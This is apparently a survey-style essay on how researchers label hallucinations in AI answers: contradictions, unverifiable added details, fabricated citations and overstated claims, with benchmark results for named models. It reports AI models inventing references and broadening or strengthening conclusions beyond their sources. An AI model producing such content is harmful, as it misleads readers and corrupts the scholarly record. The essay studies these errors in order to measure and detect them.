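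Two different values contradict each other only if they can't both be right. If the source gives "over 100" and the answer gives "200", both can be right, as de Marneffe and colleagues note. The 200 is instead an unverifiable specific, because it is more precise than the source. Different units can also make equal values look contradictory. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that a specialised checking model with 7 billion parameters rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gave the temperature as 212°F.

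The rule misses some contradictions. If the evidence describes a trial with 120 adult participants, a claim that 150 of them were women contradicts it, even though the evidence doesn't include the number of women. A labeller therefore has to consider the limits that the evidence implies as well as the values it states.

Some studies check whether an answer is false instead of separating contradictions from unsupported additions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), annotators mark an answer as a hallucination if it contradicts the reference answer or contains a specific detail that is factually wrong. If the reference doesn't settle the matter, they consult outside sources, and they don't penalise true additions. This works for finding false answers, but the label doesn't show whether the model misread its source or added something to it.

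### "Refuted" and "not enough information"

Fact-checking datasets need a written policy for evidence that makes a claim implausible without ruling it out. FEVER, a Wikipedia-based dataset from 2018, requires explicit evidence to refute a claim. Aly and colleagues found that this led to odd labels. For example, Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer and mentions no connection with Canada. Since a person can have two nationalities, "Shakira is Canadian" would strictly be labelled "not enough information".

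The FEVEROUS annotators instead asked themselves, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" If so, they marked the claim as refuted. The Canadian claim is refuted on this test, which in effect treats the article as a complete list of her nationalities. In another example from the guidelines, the claim is that Shakira was diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, and the evidence is that she was diagnosed with diabetes at the age of ten. According to the guidelines, a specialist would recognise the claim as false, but annotators must choose "not enough information" because the inference goes beyond common knowledge.

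In FEVEROUS, evidence can refute a claim by contradicting one part of it, but must cover every part to support it. Evidence supporting a claim that a country won the most gold medals must therefore include every cell in the medal column.

The annotators' overall agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.65, but rose to 0.92 when they chose identical evidence. So most of the disagreement came from differences in the evidence they found rather than from the "misled" question. In a third of the disagreements between two annotators, one chose "not enough information", though only about 5% of the claims in the dataset have that label.

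*Get Your Vitamin C!* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduced VitaminC, a dataset built from edits to Wikipedia. For each edit that changed a fact, annotators wrote one claim that the old sentence supported and the new one refuted, and another for which the reverse was true. For example, when an edit changed the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, the claim "Prius sold less than 5 million units" went from supported to refuted. When an explicit contradiction was impossible, usually because an edit had only added or removed information, annotators used the label "not enough information" instead. That label covers about a fifth of the claim-sentence pairs based on real edits.

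The two sentences are almost identical, so a model can do well only if its verdict depends on the detail that changed. A model trained on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of such cases, and adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86%.

People also find the boundary difficult. SNLI's annotators agreed less on "neutral", its label for claims that the evidence neither implies nor rules out, than on "contradiction" (Fleiss's kappa of 0.60 against 0.77). *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) attributes such disagreement to the mixture of cases under "neutral", which includes unrelated sentences and sentences more specific than the evidence. In one of B and colleagues' tests, three annotators marked 2, 12 and 0 refutations in the same summary sentences. Elsewhere, both analysts and cybersecurity experts marked a refutation where a summary had changed "likely"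 to "highly likely". By the strict test this is an overstatement rather than a contradiction, since anything highly likely is also likely.

### Answers and sources that contradict themselves

An answer can also contradict itself. Cossio classes inconsistency within the output as intrinsic hallucination, and Alansari and Luqman treat it as a failure of faithfulness. Suppose an answer first says that a drug reduced migraine days by 38% and later says 31%, while the source gives no figure. A judge that sees one claim at a time will find two details it can't verify. It must compare the claims to see that at least one is false, provided that both describe the same patients over the same period.

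Sources also disagree with each other. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues ran a search program on 700 randomly chosen facts from the English Wikipedia (*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, 2025). The program flagged 44 as possibly inconsistent with other Wikipedia content, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the 700. The true share is probably higher because the program may have missed some.

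The same method showed that 7.3% of the "supported" claims in FEVEROUS could have been labeled "refuted" if the annotator had found a different passage. For example, one claim says a French nobleman's title was created in 1515, which matches one article, but a table on another page gives 1492. In a separate collection of Wikipedia inconsistencies, 54.7% were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one. If a date in an AI answer differs by one year from the date on the cited page, the AI may have copied it correctly from another page.

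Not every disagreement between sources is a contradiction. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) introduced a classification of search results that *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) also uses. Apart from results that agree, it has four types:

- complementary answers, which can all be correct, often because the question was vague
- conflicting opinions or research findings
- outdated information
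- misinformation, where some sources are simply wrong

Complementary answers, by definition, do not contradict each other. Outdated information often does not contradict newer information either, once the dates are included. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of guidelines that recommended 400 IU of vitamin D in 2010 and 600–800 IU in 2020. An answer that gives 400 IU as the current recommendation contradicts the newer guideline, but stating that the figure is from 2010 removes the contradiction.

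In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, did worst with conflicting opinions, handling them as the researchers intended in only 36.2% of cases, compared with 83.3% for complementary answers. When one source supports a claim and another contradicts it, a single label hides the disagreement, so a labeller should record a verdict for each source.

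## Specific details that no source supports

A labeller who finds a contradiction can point to the words in the evidence that rule the claim out. An unverifiable specific leaves nothing to point to. A model could add any of these details to the invented passage about a migraine trial without contradicting it:

| Form | Added detail |
|---|---|
| Number | Migraine days fell by 38% |
| Date | The trial ended in March 2021 |
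| Name | Anna Berg led the trial |
| Place | The patients came from three Danish hospitals |
| Version | The researchers used version 4.2 of the statistics program R |
| Quotation | One patient said, "I have my weekends back" |
| Reference | The results appeared in Berg (2022), "Preventing Migraine in Adults" |

An AI model's version can also be an unsupported detail, as when an answer has "Gemini 3 Pro" but its source has only "Gemini".

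Some kinds of unsupported detail are much easier to check than others. Journal articles, court cases and software packages have public indexes, so a search will usually show whether one exists. Quotations are harder to check because they may have no written record outside the answer, and one changed word can make a misquotation. A reader may still get some use from a figure of 38% if the true one is 37%, but a reference with the wrong title and authors won't lead them to the source.

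### True, false, non-existent or impossible to check

A search beyond the passage for such a detail could turn out in four ways.

| Added detail | What a wider search finds | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine days fell by 38% | The full trial report gives 38% | True but unsourced |
| The trial ended in March 2021 | The report gives June 2021 | False |
| Scores on the Lindqvist Headache Scale improved | There is no such scale | About something that does not exist |
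| One patient sang on the way home | Nobody recorded it | Impossible to check |

The full report contradicts the wrong date and gives the right one. The score on the invented scale can't be corrected, because the scale doesn't exist. In the last case, the patient could confirm or deny the detail, but a reader has no way to check it. This case is easy to confuse with the invented scale, because a search would also find nothing if a clinic used the scale but had never published it.

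Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, separate these cases with a decision tree. Their evidence is whatever relevant documents a web search returns, and the labeller asks up to three questions:

1. Can the web evidence settle the statement? If it can, the statement is either factual or contradictory. The labeller records whether a contradiction lies in one entity, in a relation or in the whole sentence.
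2. If the evidence cannot settle it, is it a statement of fact at all? "Lionel Messi is the best soccer player in the world" is not, so it is *subjective*.
3. If it is a statement of fact, does it concern something that does not exist? Messi's "famous airplane kick" does, so it is *invented*. The statement that he enjoys singing to his family in his free time is *unverifiable*, because he exists but no document confirms or denies the habit.

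A true detail that was missing from the original passage counts as factual in this scheme, and a false one usually counts as a contradiction. For example, giving Messi's birthday as 12 June instead of 24 June is an entity error. Only the last two cases in the table have their own labels.

This probably explains much of the distribution of errors that Mishra and colleagues found. Student annotators labelled 600 answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, all from 2023. Of ChatGPT's errors, 66.3% were contradictions, 14.2% were invented statements, 9.9% were subjective and 9.6% were unverifiable. Had the annotators compared each answer with a single short passage, they would have labelled many of the contradictions as unverifiable details instead. The annotators also had trouble telling the types apart. Their agreement was 75.1% on whether a sentence contained an error but 60.3% on the exact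 type.

Mishra and colleagues note that confirming an entity is invented requires a thorough check across several sources, whereas one reference is often enough to correct a wrong entity. Their diagram marks unverifiable statements for highlighting rather than deletion, but in the text they recommend removing such statements if the answer is to be "precisely factual".

### Why precision is a risk

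Adding a detail to a claim can never make the claim more probable. If A is the original claim and B the added detail, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

because P(B given A) is at most 1. The two sides are equal only if B is certain once A is true (or if A was impossible to begin with). The same reasoning covers a number that becomes more exact. A reduction of 38% is also a reduction of between 30% and 45%, so the exact figure cannot be more probable than the range.

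Small risks add up quickly. Suppose it is certain that the drug reduced migraine days, and a model adds the size of the reduction, the length of the trial and the country. If each detail is 80% likely to be right and the three are independent, the whole sentence is right with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

So the sentence has a 48.8% chance of containing at least one error, even though each detail is probably right. With ten independent details that are each 95% likely to be right, the chance of at least one error is still 40.1%.

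The details in a real answer are seldom independent. A model that has the right trial in its parametric knowledge may get all three right, while one that has confused two trials may get all three wrong. The probability that all three are right can range from 40%, if no two are ever wrong at once, to 80%, if they are always right or wrong together. The 51.2% from the independent case falls within this range.

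A score that counts each claim separately does not show this risk. The sentence about the drug contains one certain claim and three that are each 80% likely to be right, so its expected score is 85%. That is a fair measure of the share of claims that are right, but a reader who copies the sentence into a report needs all four to be right.

Detailed answers can still be better than vague ones. "The drug had some effect" is very unlikely to be wrong, but it is nearly useless. The inequality compares a claim with the same claim plus a detail, not one speaker with another. A colleague who can name the hospital and the month has probably read the trial report, and is a better guide than one who can't. If the passage given to the model states the detail, P(B given A) is close to 1, and including the detail adds almost no risk of error. The details to worry about are the ones a model adds that aren't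 in the text it was given.

### A real source without the claimed detail

An added detail is especially hard to notice when it comes with a genuine citation. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The model under test is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims.

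For the first three subjects, an AI judge extracts claims that have citations and searches the web for the cited works in up to five rounds. It reads full texts, including PDFs, whereas earlier judges often relied on the short extracts in search results. It then checks whether each cited work exists and matches the citation (the *reference* verdict) and whether the work supports the claim (the *content* verdict). A claim counts as a hallucination if either verdict is negative.

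In one example, an answer describes SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real and the citation is correct, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. The content verdict does not distinguish this contradiction from a detail that cannot be verified. Under the published instructions, which are for legal claims, the judge fails any description that the source contradicts, does not mention or only partly supports. The reference verdict is just as broad, because a real case with one wrong page number fails along with a case that never existed. Both failure rates therefore include errors other than invented details.

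Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks each whole answer for software that does not exist. An answer fails if it tells the user to install version 9.4.1 of "pandas-pro", an invented package, or if it calls a real function with an option it does not accept.

The table gives the share of claims (for programming, the share of answers) that failed in some of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues ran.

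| Model | Average | Programming | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
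| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8% | 74.6% | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

These models all date from 2025 and have successors, so the rates may not apply to current systems. The questions were also designed to be hard. For example, half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

The separate verdicts on references and content are more informative than the averages. On research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2-thinking improved about as much on references, from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking nearly always cited a real work correctly, but about half the time the work did not fully support the claim. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models could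 find papers but not open the PDFs. A reader who clicks on the link and sees that the paper exists has not checked whether it supports the claim, and errors of that kind were more common.

Longer answers gave the models more chances to make errors. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the legal questions at high instead of low reasoning effort, its failure rate fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%. But it made more claims with citations, so the number of claims in the judged sample rose from 1,184 to 1,454, and the number that failed rose from about 547 to 651. Errors also carried over within a conversation. Of the 166 incorrect references in GPT-5.2's first answers to research questions, 34 (20%) reappeared in later answers, though the share was below 10% for most of the other models tested.

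In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about things that were either obscure or fictitious. They asked, for example, how large a real but little-known painting is and who wrote a paper whose title they had made up. The models declined to answer more often when the thing was fictitious and guessed more often when it was real but obscure. So a model that declines to answer a question about an invented paper may still make up details about a real one.

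### Invented references in published papers

Invented references are the best-documented form of invented detail because a database can usually show whether a work exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 paper, cites a 2023 study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Among the citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. The fabricated citations always combined a real journal with a nonexistent article title.

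A fabricated reference can consist almost entirely of true parts. The journal exists, the named researcher works in the field, and the year is plausible, but the researcher never published that article there. Someone who checks each part separately will find nothing wrong with most of them.

Published papers now contain large numbers of fabricated references. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections and conservatively estimated that 146,932 non-existent citations appeared in 2025 alone. An audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers and identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. Both audits found a steep rise. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828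 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The two audits' totals differ so much partly because Yin's is an estimate for four collections, while the *Lancet* total counts identified cases in one.

Smaller audits had similar results. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from a single conference in late 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, the only conference with complete data for both years, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

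These counts depend on keeping false alarms rare. *Testing Our Foundations* started from 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier finding that 17% of the references in AI survey papers had problems, because the figure came from faults in extracting and classifying citations. The corrected rate of fabrication was about 0.14%. At that rate, a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of sound references would raise about seven false alarms for every fabricated reference.

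The timing of the rise suggests that language models are the main cause, but an audit cannot show who or what wrote a given reference. In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz also mentions paper mills, which sell ready-made articles, and weak checks at journals. Topaz took up the subject after a chatbot added an invented reference to a commentary it was helping to polish. Topaz checked the citations but missed it, and a journal editor queried it. In the worst case from the audit, 18 of the 30 references checked in one surgical paper were fabricated and attributed to real experts. At the time of the analysis, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted.

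*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary in the journal *PNAS* whose authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs into formatted references. Each PubMed ID identifies one record in a medical database, so looking up the numbers would have produced the right titles and authors. *PNAS* retracted the commentary in July 2026 because most of the dozen or so references that Copilot supplied could not be found in public databases.

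La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) reports on a preliminary study that found 1,655 records crediting academic works to apparently fictitious authors.

### Whether a true but unsourced detail is an error

Researchers agree that an invented reference is an error, but they disagree about whether the 38% figure is one when the full trial report confirms it. Those who count it as an error usually argue that a reader who has only the passage can't tell whether the figure is right or made up. Details that models add are also often wrong, as Maynez and colleagues found with news summaries. Fan and colleagues count such additions as errors in the instructions for their judge, which forbid a paraphrase to "add specificity or certainty beyond the authority".

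Many researchers, however, object that a true statement from memory is knowledge, and that calling it a hallucination confuses knowing things with obeying an instruction to use only the supplied text. Fan and colleagues make this argument and define a hallucination as an output that neither the model's parametric knowledge nor its input documents support. Mishra and colleagues would also accept the 38% figure, since a web search confirms it. A strict rule also penalises helpful background, such as the outside facts that journalists put in their introductions.

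Fan and colleagues' judge can therefore mark a claim as a hallucination when their definition would not. They use citations as a stand-in for the model's training data, and when a cited passage supports a claim, they treat this as a sign that the model drew on that document. But a citation that doesn't support the claim doesn't show that the training data lacks support for it. A model may have learned the 38% figure from the trial report and then cited a review that leaves it out. The judge would record a hallucination, even though the model's own knowledge supports the claim, as the definition requires.

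Much of the disagreement about whether a true figure missing from the passage is an error can be resolved by specifying what the answer was supposed to do. If the user asked only for a summary of the passage, including the figure breaks that instruction even though the figure is true. If the answer cites the passage for the figure, it falsely claims that the passage contains it. If the user asked an open question and the answer cites nothing, a true figure is not an error, though the reader still has no way to check it.

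A label scheme can record truth and support separately. RAGTruth, a collection of labelled answers, has an "implicit true" mark for details that are correct but missing from the source. The 38% figure would then be labelled "true" and "not in the passage". A detail that nobody has looked up should be marked as unchecked, not false, because a lack of evidence for it doesn't show that it is wrong.

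## Overstated claims

Searching the source is less useful for detecting an overstated claim than an invented figure, which won't appear there. The source does cover the overstated claim's subject, often in nearly the same words, but its statement is narrower or more tentative. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) lists exclusivity, along with scope and certainty, as something a claim can exaggerate. For example, a claim exaggerates exclusivity if it calls a treatment "the only effective treatment" when the source calls it "an effective treatment".

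### What an overstatement changes

The table shows six common changes, in simplified wording. The finance pair comes from *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), and the X-ray pair from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The diabetes and coffee pairs come from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). The TikTok pair is modelled on errors that *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) describes.

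| Change | Source | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Some to all | Some patients felt sick | All the patients felt sick |
| One group to everyone | Use of digital advice tools rose 12% among retail clients in Asia-Pacific in one quarter | Use of digital advice tools rose 12% |
| "May" to "does" | Lung disease may explain the extra space behind the breastbone | Lung disease explains the extra space |
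| Association to cause | Each healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of diabetes | Each healthy choice lowers the risk of diabetes |
| Past finding to general truth | Drinking coffee did not significantly increase early heartbeats | Drinking coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats |
| Opinion to fact | A senator called TikTok dangerous | TikTok is dangerous |

One sentence can contain several of these changes. Peters and Chin-Yee list the diabetes example as a change of tense, but its shift from association to cause matters more. Women with healthier habits may also differ in income or medical care, which could explain part of their lower risk.

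A claim can be broader than its evidence without using a word like "all". A *generic* is a general statement with no quantity attached, such as "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet". *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) points out that this could refer to some, many or all people. One trial is therefore enough evidence for a labeller who takes it to mean "some people", but not for one who takes it to mean "all people".

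Confident wording is a poor guide to whether a claim is overstated. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, found that more overstated claims used more words such as "will", "guaranteed" and "completely", but slightly fewer verbs such as "show" and "demonstrate". The evidence may also fully justify a firm statement. Abu Ahmad and colleagues found no dedicated measure of overclaiming, so they scored how assertive the wording was. Across the six models with complete results, these scores did not correlate with the study's measures of factual support or valid citation.

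The opposite error is *understatement*, as when "reduces migraine days" becomes "may reduce migraine days". A labeller would normally mark the weaker claim as supported, since the stronger one implies it, but the reader loses information. Understatement seems to be much rarer than overstatement. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests of newer models, no more than 7% of summaries in any condition narrowed a general conclusion, while between 8% and 73% broadened a restricted one. However, *CalBrief* (2026) reports that an explicit policy for matching conclusions to the strength of the evidence made models systematically too cautious.

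### The logic shared with added details

In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Van Deemter (2024) classifies errors by whether the input implies the output and whether the output implies the input. The examples come from systems that turn data into sentences. One input describes a cheap Italian restaurant, and the other gives a temperature above 22°C.

| Relation | Input implies output? | Output implies input? | Restaurant | Temperature |
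|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | Yes | Yes | An affordable Italian restaurant | Above 22°C |
| Too weak | Yes | No | An Italian restaurant | Above 21°C |
| Too strong | No | Yes | An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant | Above 23°C |
| Independent | No | No | A vegetarian restaurant | Below 25°C |
| Contradictory | No, it implies the opposite | No | An affordable Norwegian restaurant | Below 22°C |

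"Vegetarian" is an added detail, while "above 23°C" exaggerates a value in the input. Both outputs are "too strong" because they imply everything in the input and something more. Omitting the restaurant's price, by contrast, makes the output too weak.

If a source contains only the statement "she bought a phone", the claim "she bought an iPhone 15" overstates it by adding content. If the source contains only "some of the staff got phones", the claim "all the staff got phones" overstates it by widening the scope. Each claim implies the weaker statement in the source but goes beyond it.

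A single claim seldom implies everything in a long source, and van Deemter notes that the full analysis applies only when the output is supposed to express all of the input. For a claim c and evidence E, a labeller can instead look for a weaker statement w such that

c ⊨ w and E ⊨ w, but E does not imply c

For the iPhone claim, w is "she bought a phone". For the staff claim, it is "some of the staff got phones". Both claims meet the condition, so it doesn't distinguish an overstatement from an added detail. It doesn't exclude contradictions either. The claim "60 adults took part" contradicts the passage about a trial of 120 adults, but both imply that some adults took part. Any claim c and any evidence E meet the condition, because both imply the statement "c or E".

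This helps explain why labellers confuse the two errors. In both cases, the evidence supports a weaker claim but neither implies nor rules out the one made.

### A test based on the repair

A claim is an overstatement if weakening a word would make it match its source. If some of its content has to be removed instead, the claim contains an added detail.

| Source | Claim | Repair | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
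| She bought a phone | She bought an iPhone 15 | Remove the make and model | Added detail |
| Some of the staff got phones | All the staff got phones | Change "all" to "some" | Overstatement |
| Over 100 people came | 200 people came | Remove the figure of 200 | Added detail |
| The drug may reduce migraine days | The drug reduces migraine days | Change "reduces" to "may reduce" | Overstatement |
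| The drug may reduce migraine days | The drug reduces migraine days by 38% | Remove "by 38%" and change "reduces" to "may reduce" | Both |

The last claim needs two labels, unless the labeller splits it into two claims. If the scheme allows only one label, two careful labellers could reasonably choose different ones.

Weakening a claim sometimes means restoring words that were left out. An editor has to add the region, the type of client and the quarter to "use of digital advice tools rose 12%", and attribute "TikTok is dangerous" to the senator who said it. The logical account doesn't quite fit these cases, because neither claim implies what its source said. An overall rise of 12% does not imply a rise of 12% among retail clients in Asia-Pacific, where use could even have fallen, and TikTok could be dangerous without any senator having said so. Both claims are independent of their sources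 by van Deemter's definitions, but they are still overstatements in the ordinary sense and under the repair test.

Whether a claim is an overstatement or a contradiction depends on how literally the labeller reads the source. Van Deemter argues that labellers should consider what a sentence suggests as well as what it states. For example, "some patients felt sick" normally suggests that others did not, so the claim "all the patients felt sick" contradicts it. Under the literal reading, the same claim is an overstatement. Label schemes should therefore specify which reading to use.

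Some vague additions fit neither category. Van Deemter gives the example "This place has an amazing atmosphere", written from data that don't mention the atmosphere. The only way to correct the sentence is to delete it, but it contains no precise detail that anyone could look up. In a pilot study of advertisements, van Deemter encouraged annotators to overlook such remarks because they would be hard to prove false in court. That may be sensible for advertising, but it would be a poor rule for a medical summary that called a treatment "remarkable".

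### What "partially supported" covers

Many checking systems have no label for overstatement and put it under "partially supported". *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025), which describes a system that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it, uses this label when the paper contains the core claim but the sentence leaves out important qualifications. The other labels are "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". Haan's examples show that exaggerated claims can easily end up under different labels.

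| Claim | Source, in brief | Haan's label |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise guarantees a 50% cut in the risk of cardiovascular disease | The cut was up to 50% in some studies, and results vary | Partially supported |
| Drinking coffee cures cancer | Compounds in coffee may lower the risk of some cancers, but the evidence is inconclusive | Unsupported |
| Vitamin D supplements prevent all cases of osteoporosis | Effectiveness varies with age, dose and initial vitamin D level | Uncertain |

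All three claims are exaggerated. The coffee claim is the most extreme, since it also changes prevention into cure, and "unsupported" is a reasonable label for it. "Uncertain" is harder to defend for the vitamin D claim, because the source describes varying effectiveness clearly enough to show that "all cases" is an overstatement.

"Partially supported" also covers errors that are not overstatements, so the number of claims with that label is not a count of overstatements. If a sentence cites two papers and each supports half of it, SemanticCite checks them one at a time and may give both citations the label. A claim whose main point is correct but which includes an invented figure could also receive it.

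SemanticCite can't detect lost attribution, because its first step removes attribution from every sentence. It turns "Smith et al. (2020) found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" into "Exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%", which changes one study's finding into a statement of general fact. If the checker then marks the claim as too broad, the first step introduced that error.

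GPT-4.1 labelled all 1,111 citations in the dataset, and Haan did not have people check the labels. The best small model trained on them matched GPT-4.1's label on about 66% of held-out examples, but GPT-4.1 may itself have trouble with borderline claims. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), a test of policy briefs based on scientific papers, leading models often labelled partially supported or overstated claims as fully supported.

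### Summaries of scientific papers

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often models broaden scientific conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Two coders marked a text as "generalised" if its results included at least one of the following:

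- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a finding in the present tense
- a recommendation for action

A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from, and agreement was high, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.95.

Overall, the odds of containing a generalised conclusion were twice as high for the summaries as for the abstracts, and the differences between models were large. The next table gives the share of texts with a generalised conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already had one. The "accuracy" prompt was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

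| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they generalised. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries generalised twice as often as the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, and it was the only one of the four newer models tested with both prompts that generalised less when asked for accuracy.

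The researchers compared the AI summaries with human summaries of the same 100 medical articles, taken from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts write for other experts. The human summaries generalised about as often as the articles. The odds of generalising were 4.85 times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 30% of human summaries generalised, multiplying the odds by 4.85 would raise the share to about 68%, a little more than double. People writing for the general public or for a university's press office might also generalise more than these experts did.

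Across the models, the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with a simple request for a summary, the opposite of its intended effect. The confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 3.26, so the true effect could be small or large. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. If the prompt also led to longer summaries, that alone could raise the count, because a summary needed only one generalised conclusion to be counted.

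The researchers compared each summary with the original wording and did not judge whether the evidence justified each generalisation, so these results are not rates of false statements. The measure also depends mainly on tense. For the four older models, the number of summaries that broadened a restricted conclusion equals the number that moved from past to present tense in every condition reported. In one published example, which few readers would call a serious distortion, DeepSeek's summary of a study on weight-loss surgery changed "was associated" to "is associated" but still specified adults with obesity.

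Changing the tense of a conclusion somewhat affects how widely readers think it applies. In the later survey by Peters and colleagues, 432 people and two chatbots rated how widely 18 research conclusions applied, on a scale from 1 ("only to the people studied") to 5 ("all people"). They rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than generics on average. Psychologists and biomedical researchers gave generics lower ratings than laypeople did. A researcher may therefore consider a summary fair even when a layperson would think it applies more widely.

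### Evidence from newer models

The ten models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested all date from March 2025 or earlier, and all have successors. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models, but several later studies give evidence on whether the problem remains.

In the 2026 survey, people and two models also chose which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording, "XYZ is an effective treatment", 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. DeepSeek-V3.1, by contrast, usually chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as did 64% of people.

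Belem and colleagues studied certainty separately from scope. They had five models rewrite 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which version expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original. Certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of cases when the models simply paraphrased the scientific sentences, and in up to 75.3% when they rewrote them as news. These figures include decreases, but most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

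Rewriting a text repeatedly can make overstatement worse. A Claude 4.5 model raised the certainty of the radiology sentences in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. Journalistic phrasing is a plausible cause of the news results, since "scientists have discovered" omits "may". But people agreed only weakly about which version was more certain (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25). The AI judge matched the average human opinion better than individual people did, so the general direction of the results is more trustworthy than any single verdict.

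A model can also overstate a claim when it combines sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this *smoothing* in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. A smoothed claim draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. One report claimed that three techniques for speeding up AI models would together prevent delays in very large ones. The sources showed that each technique could help in some settings, but nobody had tested all three together. A checker that looked at each technique separately could find support for each and miss the overstatement.

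To measure smoothing, the researchers extract the main conclusions from a report and run two AI searches through the documents it cites. One search looks for support, and the other looks for limits, exceptions and counter-evidence. A judge then compares the conclusion with both sets of findings and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, with 3 or more counting as material. On 65 research questions about AI, the share of claims scoring 3 or more was:

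| System | Materially smoothed claims |
|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27.4% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% |

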